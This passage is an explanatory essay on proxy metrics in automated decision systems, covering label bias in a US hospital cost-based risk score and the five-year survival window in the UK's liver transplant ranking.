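# Proxy metrics in automated decision systems and the needs of the people affected

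## What a proxy metric is and what to ask of a system that uses one

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an organisation uses in place of something it finds hard to measure. Suppose a school has twenty places in a reading class and two hundred pupils who might benefit. The teachers cannot directly observe how much help each child needs, so they set a short spelling test and give the places to the twenty lowest scorers. The test is easy to run and treats every child alike, and it probably finds many poor readers. It also selects fluent readers who cannot spell and misses children who have memorised word lists but cannot follow a paragraph.

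Hospitals, insurers and government agencies make the same substitution for far more people, and they increasingly use software to do it. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, decisions about individuals, such as who receives home care or whose benefits stop. The deploying organisation is the agency, insurer or hospital that uses the system, which it has often bought from a separate vendor. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

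### Purpose, need, proxy and rule

The stated purpose of a system is what the organisation says the system is for, in law, contracts or public documents. The school's might be "to help struggling readers". The need is what the affected person requires from the decision. Here that is some months of good teaching, and in other settings it could be treatment, hours of care or a correct payment. The proxy metric is the spelling score. The decision rule turns the score into an outcome, in this case "the lowest twenty get a place". People who argue about these systems often confuse the four, which makes it hard to tell what has gone wrong. For example, the parents of the child who came twenty-first may object to the number of places but not to the test.

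Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that almost every decision process, with or without a computer, relies on a proxy for the ideal criterion, because nobody can measure that criterion directly or specify it fully in advance. Using a proxy is therefore not in itself a fault. Whether a system deserves criticism depends on how far the proxy departs from people's needs, whose needs those are, and who chose the proxy.

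### From score to decision

Some systems compute scores with a fixed formula written by officials or engineers, such as a set number of points for each difficulty with washing or dressing. These systems don't learn from data, but they can still rest on a poor proxy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch had reported from Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit in the United Kingdom. The system measured a claimant's monthly income as the wages received within a one-month period that began with the claim. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments fall in one period. The software then treated £2,000 as the monthly wage and reduced the next benefit payment accordingly.

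Other systems use a model learned from data. Developers collect past records that pair what was known about each person with some later outcome, called the target variable or label. Training automatically adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then estimate the outcome for a new person from their details, often as a probability. Someone still has to choose the target variable, and that choice usually introduces the proxy.

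A system needs a rule to turn a score into a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses R(x) for the risk of an outcome for a person with characteristics x. The common rule is to act whenever R(x) exceeds a threshold t, which depends on a budget or on a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

Where places are scarce, the organisation often ranks people and serves them from the top until the money runs out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of thirty people, in three priority groups of ten, and fifteen places. Everyone in the top group gets a place, members of the middle group each have a one-in-two chance of getting one of the remaining five, and the bottom group gets nothing. If two more people join the top group, the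 chance in the middle group drops to three in ten. If the budget falls to eight places, the middle group gets nothing either. An organisation could instead reserve a share of the places for each group. Splitting the fifteen places 50, 30 and 20 per cent, for example, would give members of the three groups chances of 75, 45 and 30 per cent, so no group would be shut out. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the relative gap between, for example, two ethnic groups spread unevenly across the priority groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. The same scores can therefore lead to mild or severe inequality, depending on a budget the modellers never see.

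A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a person whom the system flags although he or she lacks the thing it is meant to find. A false negative is a person who has it and whom the system passes over. Lowering the threshold for a flag produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. Which of them hurts the affected person depends on what the flag brings: in the reading class the false negative loses out, while in a fraud system the false positive faces an investigation for nothing. (Cofone and Strandburg use "positive" for any decision that benefits the person, so their terms need translating in fraud and policing cases.)

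The two errors seldom do equal harm. Cofone and Strandburg argue that denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more social harm than giving them to a family that does not, so a benefits system should lean towards paying. An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In their example, a system with a 10 per cent error rate overall is right 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another.

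### Accurate about the wrong thing

When developers report that a model is accurate, they mean that its outputs match the target variable. Accuracy does not measure how well the target variable matches the need. A model that predicted next year's spelling marks perfectly would still send a fluent reader who cannot spell to the reading class. If the gap between the target variable and the need differs across groups, the resulting error is called label bias. Publishing the model's code does not correct this error since, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a mismatched target undermines transparent and opaque models alike.

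Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose target variables. Mostly they made do with the data they already had. Several held to hard cut-offs for predictive performance, while the same group was willing to bend on whether the target meant what they wanted it to mean. One participant, who was building a model of diabetes complications, began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely tied to the data at hand. (The aim there was to demonstrate a method, and the participant would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.)

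Another participant had built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. Then the data scientist noticed that the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic planned to run the model on everyone who came in. The accuracy figure had not revealed this problem. The team found no remedy and dropped the project. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but they show how competent people can come to choose a bad target.

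Even when the target is well chosen, good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this among the recurring faults of systems that decide by prediction, separately from the mismatch between target and goal. For example, a school can know which pupils will drop out without knowing what would keep them. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system which suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success.

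### How proxy and need come apart

Some proxies are poor measures of the need from the start. Many American school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill does not change that much in a year, so the score cannot have tracked it closely.

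Other proxies closely match what they stand for only in some groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Taller people still generally report greater heights, but the profiles exaggerate the average difference between the sexes. American hospitals have the same problem when they use past spending to measure illness, because patients with poorer access to care cost less than equally sick patients with better access.

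A proxy can also start out close to what it stands for and drift away once an organisation manages people by it. The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, gave the classic statement of this in a paper on British monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in 1976 in the volume of a Sydney conference, identifies it as the source of Goodhart's law. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) quotes the popular version, which came later: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities with the more general restatement.

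Goodhart has since applied his law to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who can, with some effort, alter the data a system holds on them. The more weight the system gives a characteristic, the more people gain by altering it, so a model trained on unaltered records makes errors on the next group of people, who have altered theirs. A statistician who foresees this can correct the predictions, but people still put effort into manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

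In a 1976 essay, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) proposed what he called pessimistic laws. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the "more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried, useless interviews. When the office rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service.

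In care and welfare, this pressure on staff probably matters more than manipulation by claimants. Cofone and Strandburg stress that claimants have limited power to game even a fully transparent system. A proxy can also drift from what it is meant to measure without anyone acting in bad faith. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) found that medical spending overstates need more often among patients already enrolled in a care programme, probably because closer supervision costs money.

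### Construct validity, and whose idea of need

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they cannot observe directly, such as need, risk or teaching skill. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct its users intend. Jacobs and Wallach break this down into questions that a layperson can ask. Does the measure cover everything relevant and leave out what is irrelevant? Do the results look plausible? Do they agree with other, well-tested measures of the same thing, or do they follow something else? What happens to people when an organisation acts on the results? Validity is a matter of degree, and no measure is completely valid.

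The school could check its spelling test by having a teacher listen to thirty children read and comparing the teacher's judgments with the scores. It could also check whether low scores mainly go to children who speak another language at home. A reliability check would test whether the same person gets the same result on a different day. Jacobs and Wallach think the developers of Universal Credit might have caught the two-paycheque fault if they had checked that a claimant's measured income stayed the same no matter which day the month began.

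But agreement between measures can mislead. COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree well with those of other tools built on arrests, and that agreement would hide the difference between arrests and crimes.

All such checks require some agreement about what the construct means, and there may be none about need. An elderly woman leaving hospital may say that she needs to manage her own stairs. Her doctor may be thinking of the infection that could bring her back, and the person who holds the budget may recognise only care that prevents a larger bill. Liu and colleagues identify a further choice that no amount of data will settle, which is whether to give priority to the people who would fare worst without help or to those who would benefit most from it. The two groups differ whenever the worst-off would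 gain little from the help available. Putting the worst-off first fits common intuitions about fairness but may reduce the total benefit. Liu and colleagues ask only that organisations make the choice explicit and open to deliberation. That seems a minimum requirement, since the choice of target variable could otherwise settle the question without any discussion.

### What to ask

The first thing to ask about is the choice of metric, because the people who make it have interests of their own. Cofone and Strandburg describe designers and buyers of such systems as agents of the public whose incentives predictably diverge from its interests. They may prefer a proxy because it is cheap, administratively convenient or strategically useful, while others bear much of the harm from its errors. An organisation that must provide a service to everyone it approves saves money on each wrongful refusal.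 Automation moves this kind of discretion from front-line work to design and procurement, so a reviewer may learn more from the contract than from the conduct of any front-line worker.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with real outcomes, and that a serious assessment has to examine the organisation around it. Much depends on who can act when the system is wrong. Override lets a front-line worker replace the output before the decision takes effect. Escalation passes a case to someone with more authority to decide it. In an appeal, the affected person asks for a decision already made to be reviewed and changed. Rollback means suspending or withdrawing the whole system and undoing its decisions. Of these powers, the affected person normally has only the right to appeal.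 Liu and colleagues similarly write that decision-makers have agency to act, while those subject to the decisions can only respond, appeal or contest.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Whose metric does the system optimise? | The contract and tender; design documents that name the formula or target variable; staff performance targets. Compare them with the stated purpose. |
| Who is served first? | The ranking rule or threshold, the budget, and the share of each group that receives the service |
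| Who bears each kind of error? | False positive and false negative rates for each group, checked against a careful review of sample cases |
| Who can override the output? | Staff manuals, logs of how often workers depart from the output, and any penalty for doing so |
| Who can escalate a case? | Written procedures that name the senior decision-maker; numbers of cases and waiting times |
| Who can appeal, and does it work? | Decision letters, the governing law, and counts of appeals and reversals |
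| Who can roll the system back? | Termination clauses, the powers of ministers, boards and courts, and records of suspensions and repayments |

Error rates are especially worth pressing for. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations can publish them by group without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the system, which leaves few good grounds for refusal. But rates computed from a model's own test data measure how well it predicts the target variable, so they miss the errors that arise when that variable is a bad proxy. If many appeals succeed, that is also a warning, but people who appeal are rarely typical of everyone refused, and a low number of appeals may mean only that the refusal letter was hard to understand.

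## Health spending used as a measure of illness in US hospitals

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex medical needs, aiming to deal with problems before they become emergencies. Patients in these programmes get a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Nurses and appointments are expensive, so places are limited, and health systems use commercial software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

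*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital, but did not name the tool. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, and Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified the product as Impact Pro. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer.

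### How the score worked

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The claims recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers deliberately excluded race from the inputs.

The hospital scored its patients in each enrolment period. Those above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider whether the programme would help.

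The score's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs so that the programme could meet them. Ideally, a health system would know how much a place in the programme would improve each patient's health, but past records rarely establish that causal effect. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developers used spending as a proxy for need. The study tested only the use of spending as a proxy, so it does not show whether care management helps the sickest patients most.

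### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained records for all the hospital's primary care patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015 in risk-based contracts, under which an insurer passes some of the financial risk of a patient's care to the hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All the patients had insurance. The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and its target variable, along with the patients' later diagnoses and laboratory results.

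The score was built to predict the cost of patients' care and did so well for both Black and White patients, so a reviewer who checked only those predictions would have called the software unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in blood sugar control alone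 implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

The explanation is that Black patients have lower health costs than equally ill White patients. The difference is $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. The study could not determine how much each contributes, but they all affect the score in the same way, by lowering spending without lowering illness.

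Black patients in the sample had slightly higher scores on average than White patients, and their care cost about 12 per cent more. But they also had 58 per cent more chronic conditions, so their scores should have been much higher. A hospital that checked only whether the software gave Black patients lower scores would have missed this problem.

To estimate how the gap affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two wherever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase is best read as a measure of how large the gap was. A hospital could not match it just by buying a better score, because the simulation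 relies on illnesses that become known only later and never swaps in a sicker White patient.

### The mathematics of label bias

Write s for a patient's score, C for cost in the following year and H for the number of chronic conditions. E[C | s, A] is then the average cost of patients in group A who have score s. The software came close to meeting this condition at every score:

E[C | s, A] = E[C | s, B]

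A programme meant for the sickest patients needs a different one:

E[H | s, A] = E[H | s, B]

A score that predicts cost accurately for two groups of patients may not accurately compare how sick they are. Suppose each chronic condition leads to an average of k dollars of spending, and k differs between the groups. A perfect predictor of cost gives a patient with H conditions the score s = kH, so a patient with score s has s/k conditions. At any given score, the group with the lower k is therefore sicker.

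Suppose a hypothetical programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, and patients incur $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,600 in group B. A patient in group A qualifies with five conditions, but a patient in group B needs seven, because six bring the predicted cost to only $9,600. The model predicts cost correctly, yet the programme turns away group B patients with six conditions and admits group A patients with five. At a predicted cost of exactly $10,000, group B would average 6.25 conditions, 25 per cent more than the 5 in group A, which is close to the gap at the hospital's own cut-off.

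*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) turns this into a general definition. It considers the best possible prediction of the proxy, made with full knowledge of each person's characteristics and group. The proxy is biased if people in different groups with the same prediction still differ in their average true need. Better modelling cannot remove this bias. Developers often respond to poor performance in one group by fitting a separate model for it, but if the target is cost, that can make the treatment of equally sick people less equal. In the example, a separate model would lead the software to predict lower costs for group B.

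The definition also suggests looking for bias where group membership affects spending for reasons other than illness, for example when one group has more trouble reaching a clinic. The effect of illness on spending does not cause bias by itself.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and excluding race from all three. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

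The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs or conditions in the test group.

| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
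| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The share of Black patients still nearly doubled between the first model and the last, so a developer who compared only these accuracy figures might miss how much the choice of label matters. The 26.7 per cent is probably a better guide than the simulated 46.5 per cent to what a new label could achieve in practice.

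The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This largely answers the concern that the original finding was peculiar to one hospital. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. (Chicago Booth Review, a business school magazine, reported 86 per cent, but the paper's own counts give 84.) Some bias remained, which is unsurprising because the index still included cost.

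### Was cost a reasonable choice?

There is a respectable case for using spending to measure illness. Sick people generally cost more, and insurers already record spending, while there is no single agreed measure of health. Most of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar models. Saving money was also one of the programme's legitimate aims. A hospital that bears the financial risk of its patients' care has good reason to identify those whose care is expensive, and money saved on avoidable emergencies can pay for other treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable.

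Cost and illness are correlated across the whole population, but the programme has to choose among people near a cut-off, where a systematic difference of $1,801 a year matters. A general correlation guarantees little about who will be selected: the three retrained models chose quite different groups of people even though their predictions were also highly correlated.

Saving money is a weaker reason for predicting total cost than it first appears. Care management tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home, and any savings come from preventing crises. A hospital that wanted to save money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs. The patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5 per cent of those costs, against 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total cost, and the avoidable-cost model selected 50 per cent more Black patients. Even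 the model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs, so the hospital could have selected patients by illness while giving up very little of the spending it had a realistic chance of preventing.

The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed, and the barriers that reduce spending also reduce diagnoses. The study therefore probably understated how much sicker the Black patients were.

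UnitedHealth Group defended Impact Pro in a statement carried by Government Technology, saying the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but the study's criticism is that the model predicts cost rather than illness. In a later statement to the magazine Undark, an Optum spokesperson blamed "one health system's incorrect use" of the tool. That complaint is partly justified if hospitals were never meant to use predicted cost to choose patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe that use as standard across the industry.

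Optum told Nature that the study's conclusion was "misleading" because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. In the study's data, Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9 per cent. The patients who enrolled also had about as many chronic conditions as random selection would have produced. Factors other than medical judgment, such as which practice a patient attended, affected enrolment, so these figures are not a clean test of the doctors. They do show that the freedom to depart from the score did little to correct it.

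### When more data makes predictions worse

A hospital that cannot change the label may not get better predictions by adding more information about each patient. Developers commonly assume that more information helps, because a model can give no weight to whatever is useless, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this reasoning can fail under label bias.

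Suppose the two groups from the earlier example are equally large at every level of illness, and the model's only input is the number of conditions each patient has. It will then predict the average cost, $1,800 per condition, and patients in both groups will enter the programme once they have six conditions, at a predicted cost of $10,800. Now add an input, such as an address, that reveals which group a patient belongs to but gives no new information about illness. The model's cost predictions become exactly right, and the programme goes back to admitting group A patients with five conditions and group B patients only with seven.

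In general terms, let Y be the true need, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs a model already has and Z an extra input. The developers train two models to predict Y′, one with Z and one without, and then measure how far each set of predictions falls from Y. Adding Z changes the average squared error by

V − 2K

Here V is the amount by which Z reduces the unexplained variation in the proxy, and it is never negative. K is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true need among people who are alike in X. It is positive if, among these people, those whom the fuller model scores higher have greater need. If K is zero or negative, and Z affects the predictions at all, adding Z makes predictions of need worse. In the example K is exactly zero, because patients with the same number of conditions have the same need.

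The rule is simpler for a single extra input that enters the model linearly. The developer should leave it out if, among people alike in the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy and the true need in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have identical arrest records, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, a model that includes it will predict arrests better and crime worse.

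They then returned to the hospital case, using synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect privacy. Both of their models predicted future cost. One used all 150 available inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They judged each model by how many of the patients it selected went on to have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients.

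More information helps, as developers expect, if a proxy differs from the need only by random error unrelated to the inputs. Developers therefore have to know why the proxy differs from the need, which they cannot learn from the proxy alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true need in a small sample and using those measurements to choose the inputs. This might be affordable even where retraining on the true need is not.

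### How to look for the fault

Some of the original researchers later published *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such software. It distinguishes two faults. Some systems estimate the right quantity, but less accurately for certain groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and they work less well on Black patients, probably because developers tested them mostly on White ones. Other systems estimate the wrong quantity. The researchers found this second fault far more common in their work, and routine accuracy checks do not reveal it.

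The Algorithmic Bias Playbook recommends that an organisation list all the algorithms it uses, screen each for bias, retrain or suspend those that fail, and put a senior person in charge of preventing future bias. To screen an algorithm, staff write down its "ideal target", which is what it ought to predict given the decision it informs, and its "actual target", the variable it does predict. They then plot the ideal target against the algorithm's score for each group. In the hospital case, the graph would show the number of chronic conditions at each score for Black and White patients.

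The playbook lists other mismatches. Clinics that try to predict which patients will choose to miss an appointment train their models on all missed appointments, including those of patients who had no way to get there. Emergency departments rank arrivals partly by the resources they are likely to use, which vary with race and insurance. At one academic medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses were asked to list the critical conditions they would least want to miss. Hospital records showed that the existing ranking caught these conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

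The playbook advises organisations to worry about the target rather than whether the model uses race. The hospital case supports this, since leaving out race did not prevent the bias. The later result on extra inputs qualifies the advice, because the choice of inputs can improve or worsen the results when an organisation cannot replace a biased target.

All this assumes that someone can measure the ideal target, or something close to it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test for cases where nobody can. Discriminant validity, a part of construct validity, concerns whether a measure captures something it shouldn't. The auditor names one or more outcomes that are acceptable stand-ins for the goal, and one outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The auditor then tests whether the model predicts the acceptable outcomes better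 than the forbidden one.

Coston first recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, using held-out data, so that each prediction is as good as the score allows. Coston then calculates how far each person's prediction for each outcome was from the truth and compares the errors. The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones, and the model passes only if there is strong evidence against this. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

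Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from an admission test and undergraduate marks. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91 per cent of applicants. A version that Coston trained to hide race did not pass either. The test did not show that COMPAS, the court risk tool, predicted new arrests better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. COMPAS also narrowly missed passing for race.

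The 91 per cent figure needs some caution because 93 per cent of applicants in these data were white. After recalibration, an uninformative score could give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white and be nearly right for most of them, while doing no better than a coin toss on whether their grades were above the median. The test therefore seems to favour whichever outcome is more lopsided. Another of Coston's figures does not depend on how common each outcome is, and it supports the same conclusion about race. In random pairs of one white and one non-white applicant, the model scored the white applicant higher 89 per cent of the time. For pairs of one applicant with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades, the equivalent figure was 63 per cent.

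The test probably would not have exposed the flaw in the hospital score. An auditor who accepted high cost as a proxy for need, as most of the industry did, would have checked the score against cost, which it predicted well. Coston acknowledges that a model can pass the test while predicting a poor proxy. To catch the flaw, the auditor would have had to name cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the acceptable one. Anyone with the data to do that could instead compare illness among patients with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

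### Who could find the fault and who could fix it

Only the vendor could change the label in its product, and the playbook warns that outside vendors may not let customers change it. A hospital could move its cut-offs, give its doctors better information, stop using the score, or train its own model if it had the staff and data. Many patients did not know that such software existed, so they could not challenge a score.

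The fault should have been easier to find, since detecting it required no access to the vendor's code. In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer and co-authors point out that an auditor needs only the scores and some data on the outcome that matters. The hospital had both, yet the software came into very wide use without its makers, its buyers or any regulator noticing the fault. According to Nature, the researchers found it by chance, during routine checks in a study of how well the programmes worked. Outsiders can rarely look for such faults, because companies keep their algorithms secret and hospitals have to protect their patients' records.

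On 25 October 2019, within days of publication, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reported that the letter cited a state ban on insurers' use of discriminatory algorithms. Neither New York nor the company appears to have published an outcome.

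It is also unclear whether the product changed. When the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better label for a future version. The 84 per cent reduction comes from an experiment they ran together. Optum does not seem to have confirmed publicly that hospitals received a version with the new label.

There is more evidence of change elsewhere, although most of it comes from the researchers. By 2021 they had worked with dozens of organisations, including Harvard Pilgrim Health Care and Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina. They report that retrained algorithms worked better for everyone, but the playbook gives few figures to support this. Obermeyer has disclosed speaking or consulting fees from several health companies, including the insurer Anthem. One partner wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes.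 The usual model would have treated patients with no blood sugar test on record as having normal results. The partner instead trained a model only on patients who had been tested, used it to find untested people at high risk, and planned to send them home testing kits. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in lower-income neighbourhoods.

The actuarial profession, which had helped make cost the standard measure of accuracy, was still studying the issue six years after the paper. In *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025), the American Academy of Actuaries calls algorithmic bias a growing concern for its members and says its data science committee is exploring it.

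## Predicted survival used to rank patients for liver transplants in the UK

The UK's system for allocating donated livers predicts survival. This is much closer to what patients need than spending, which American hospitals mistakenly predicted when they wanted to find illness. The dispute over the UK system is mainly about how many years of survival to count.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, had 781 people on its liver transplant list on 31 March 2025, according to its *Liver transplantation report*. Until 2018, a donated liver usually went to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and doctors there chose a patient by estimated need. On 20 March 2018, the agency introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which offers livers donated by adults after brain death to named patients across the country. It ranks most of those patients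 by a Transplant Benefit Score. According to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, the purpose is to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

The score originated with a working group that began in November 2013. According to the current allocation policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the date of registration. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

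### How the score ranks patients

Some patients are offered a liver before anyone with a score, including super-urgent patients, children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma, and people who need a liver together with a heart or lungs. If none of them takes the liver, a computer randomly selects the group to be offered it next. There is a 90% chance that it selects people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the main adult liver cancer, who are ranked by score, and a 10% chance that it selects people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time.

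The score depends on the liver as well as the patient, so the ranking changes from donor to donor. It uses 16 characteristics of the patient, including age, blood test results and the size of any tumour, and six of the donor, such as age and cause of death. Only patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight are eligible.

Two statistical models supply the forecasts. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, call them M1, for survival on the waiting list, and M2, for survival after a transplant. Each starts from a baseline curve S_b(t), the probability that a reference patient is still alive after t years, and adjusts it to the individual:

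S(t) = S_b(t)^r

The number r combines the patient's characteristics, each with its own weight, and is higher for people at greater risk. If a reference patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a year, a patient with r = 2 has a 64 per cent chance.

Now let S₁(t) be the patient's survival curve with the liver on offer and S₀(t) the curve without a transplant. The score is the area between the two curves over the first five years:

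Score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

This is the number of the next five years that the patient can expect to live with the transplant, minus the number without it.

### What a five-year limit does

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups attribute the five-year limit on predicted survival to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The limit was a cautious choice, since forecasting survival over thirty years would have involved a lot of guesswork, but it can change which patient ranks first.

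This example uses two invented patients and assumes that the forecasts are certain. Patient A is 64 and would live for 1 year without a transplant or 5 years with one, a gain of 4 years. Patient B is 27 and would live for 2 years without a transplant or 32 years with one, a gain of 30 years.

| Years of survival counted | Patient A's score | Patient B's score | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
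| Up to 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Up to 6 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Up to 10 | 4 | 8 | B |
| No limit | 4 | 30 | B |

The maximum score is five, which only a patient who would otherwise die immediately could reach. If every patient were certain to live at least five years after a transplant, the score would equal five minus the number of years they were expected to live without one. Although the scheme is named for benefit, it would then rank patients only by urgency.

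In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, recipients aged 70 and over lived for an average of 6.49 years after transplant, and every younger group averaged more than 11. These averages count only years within the study's follow-up.

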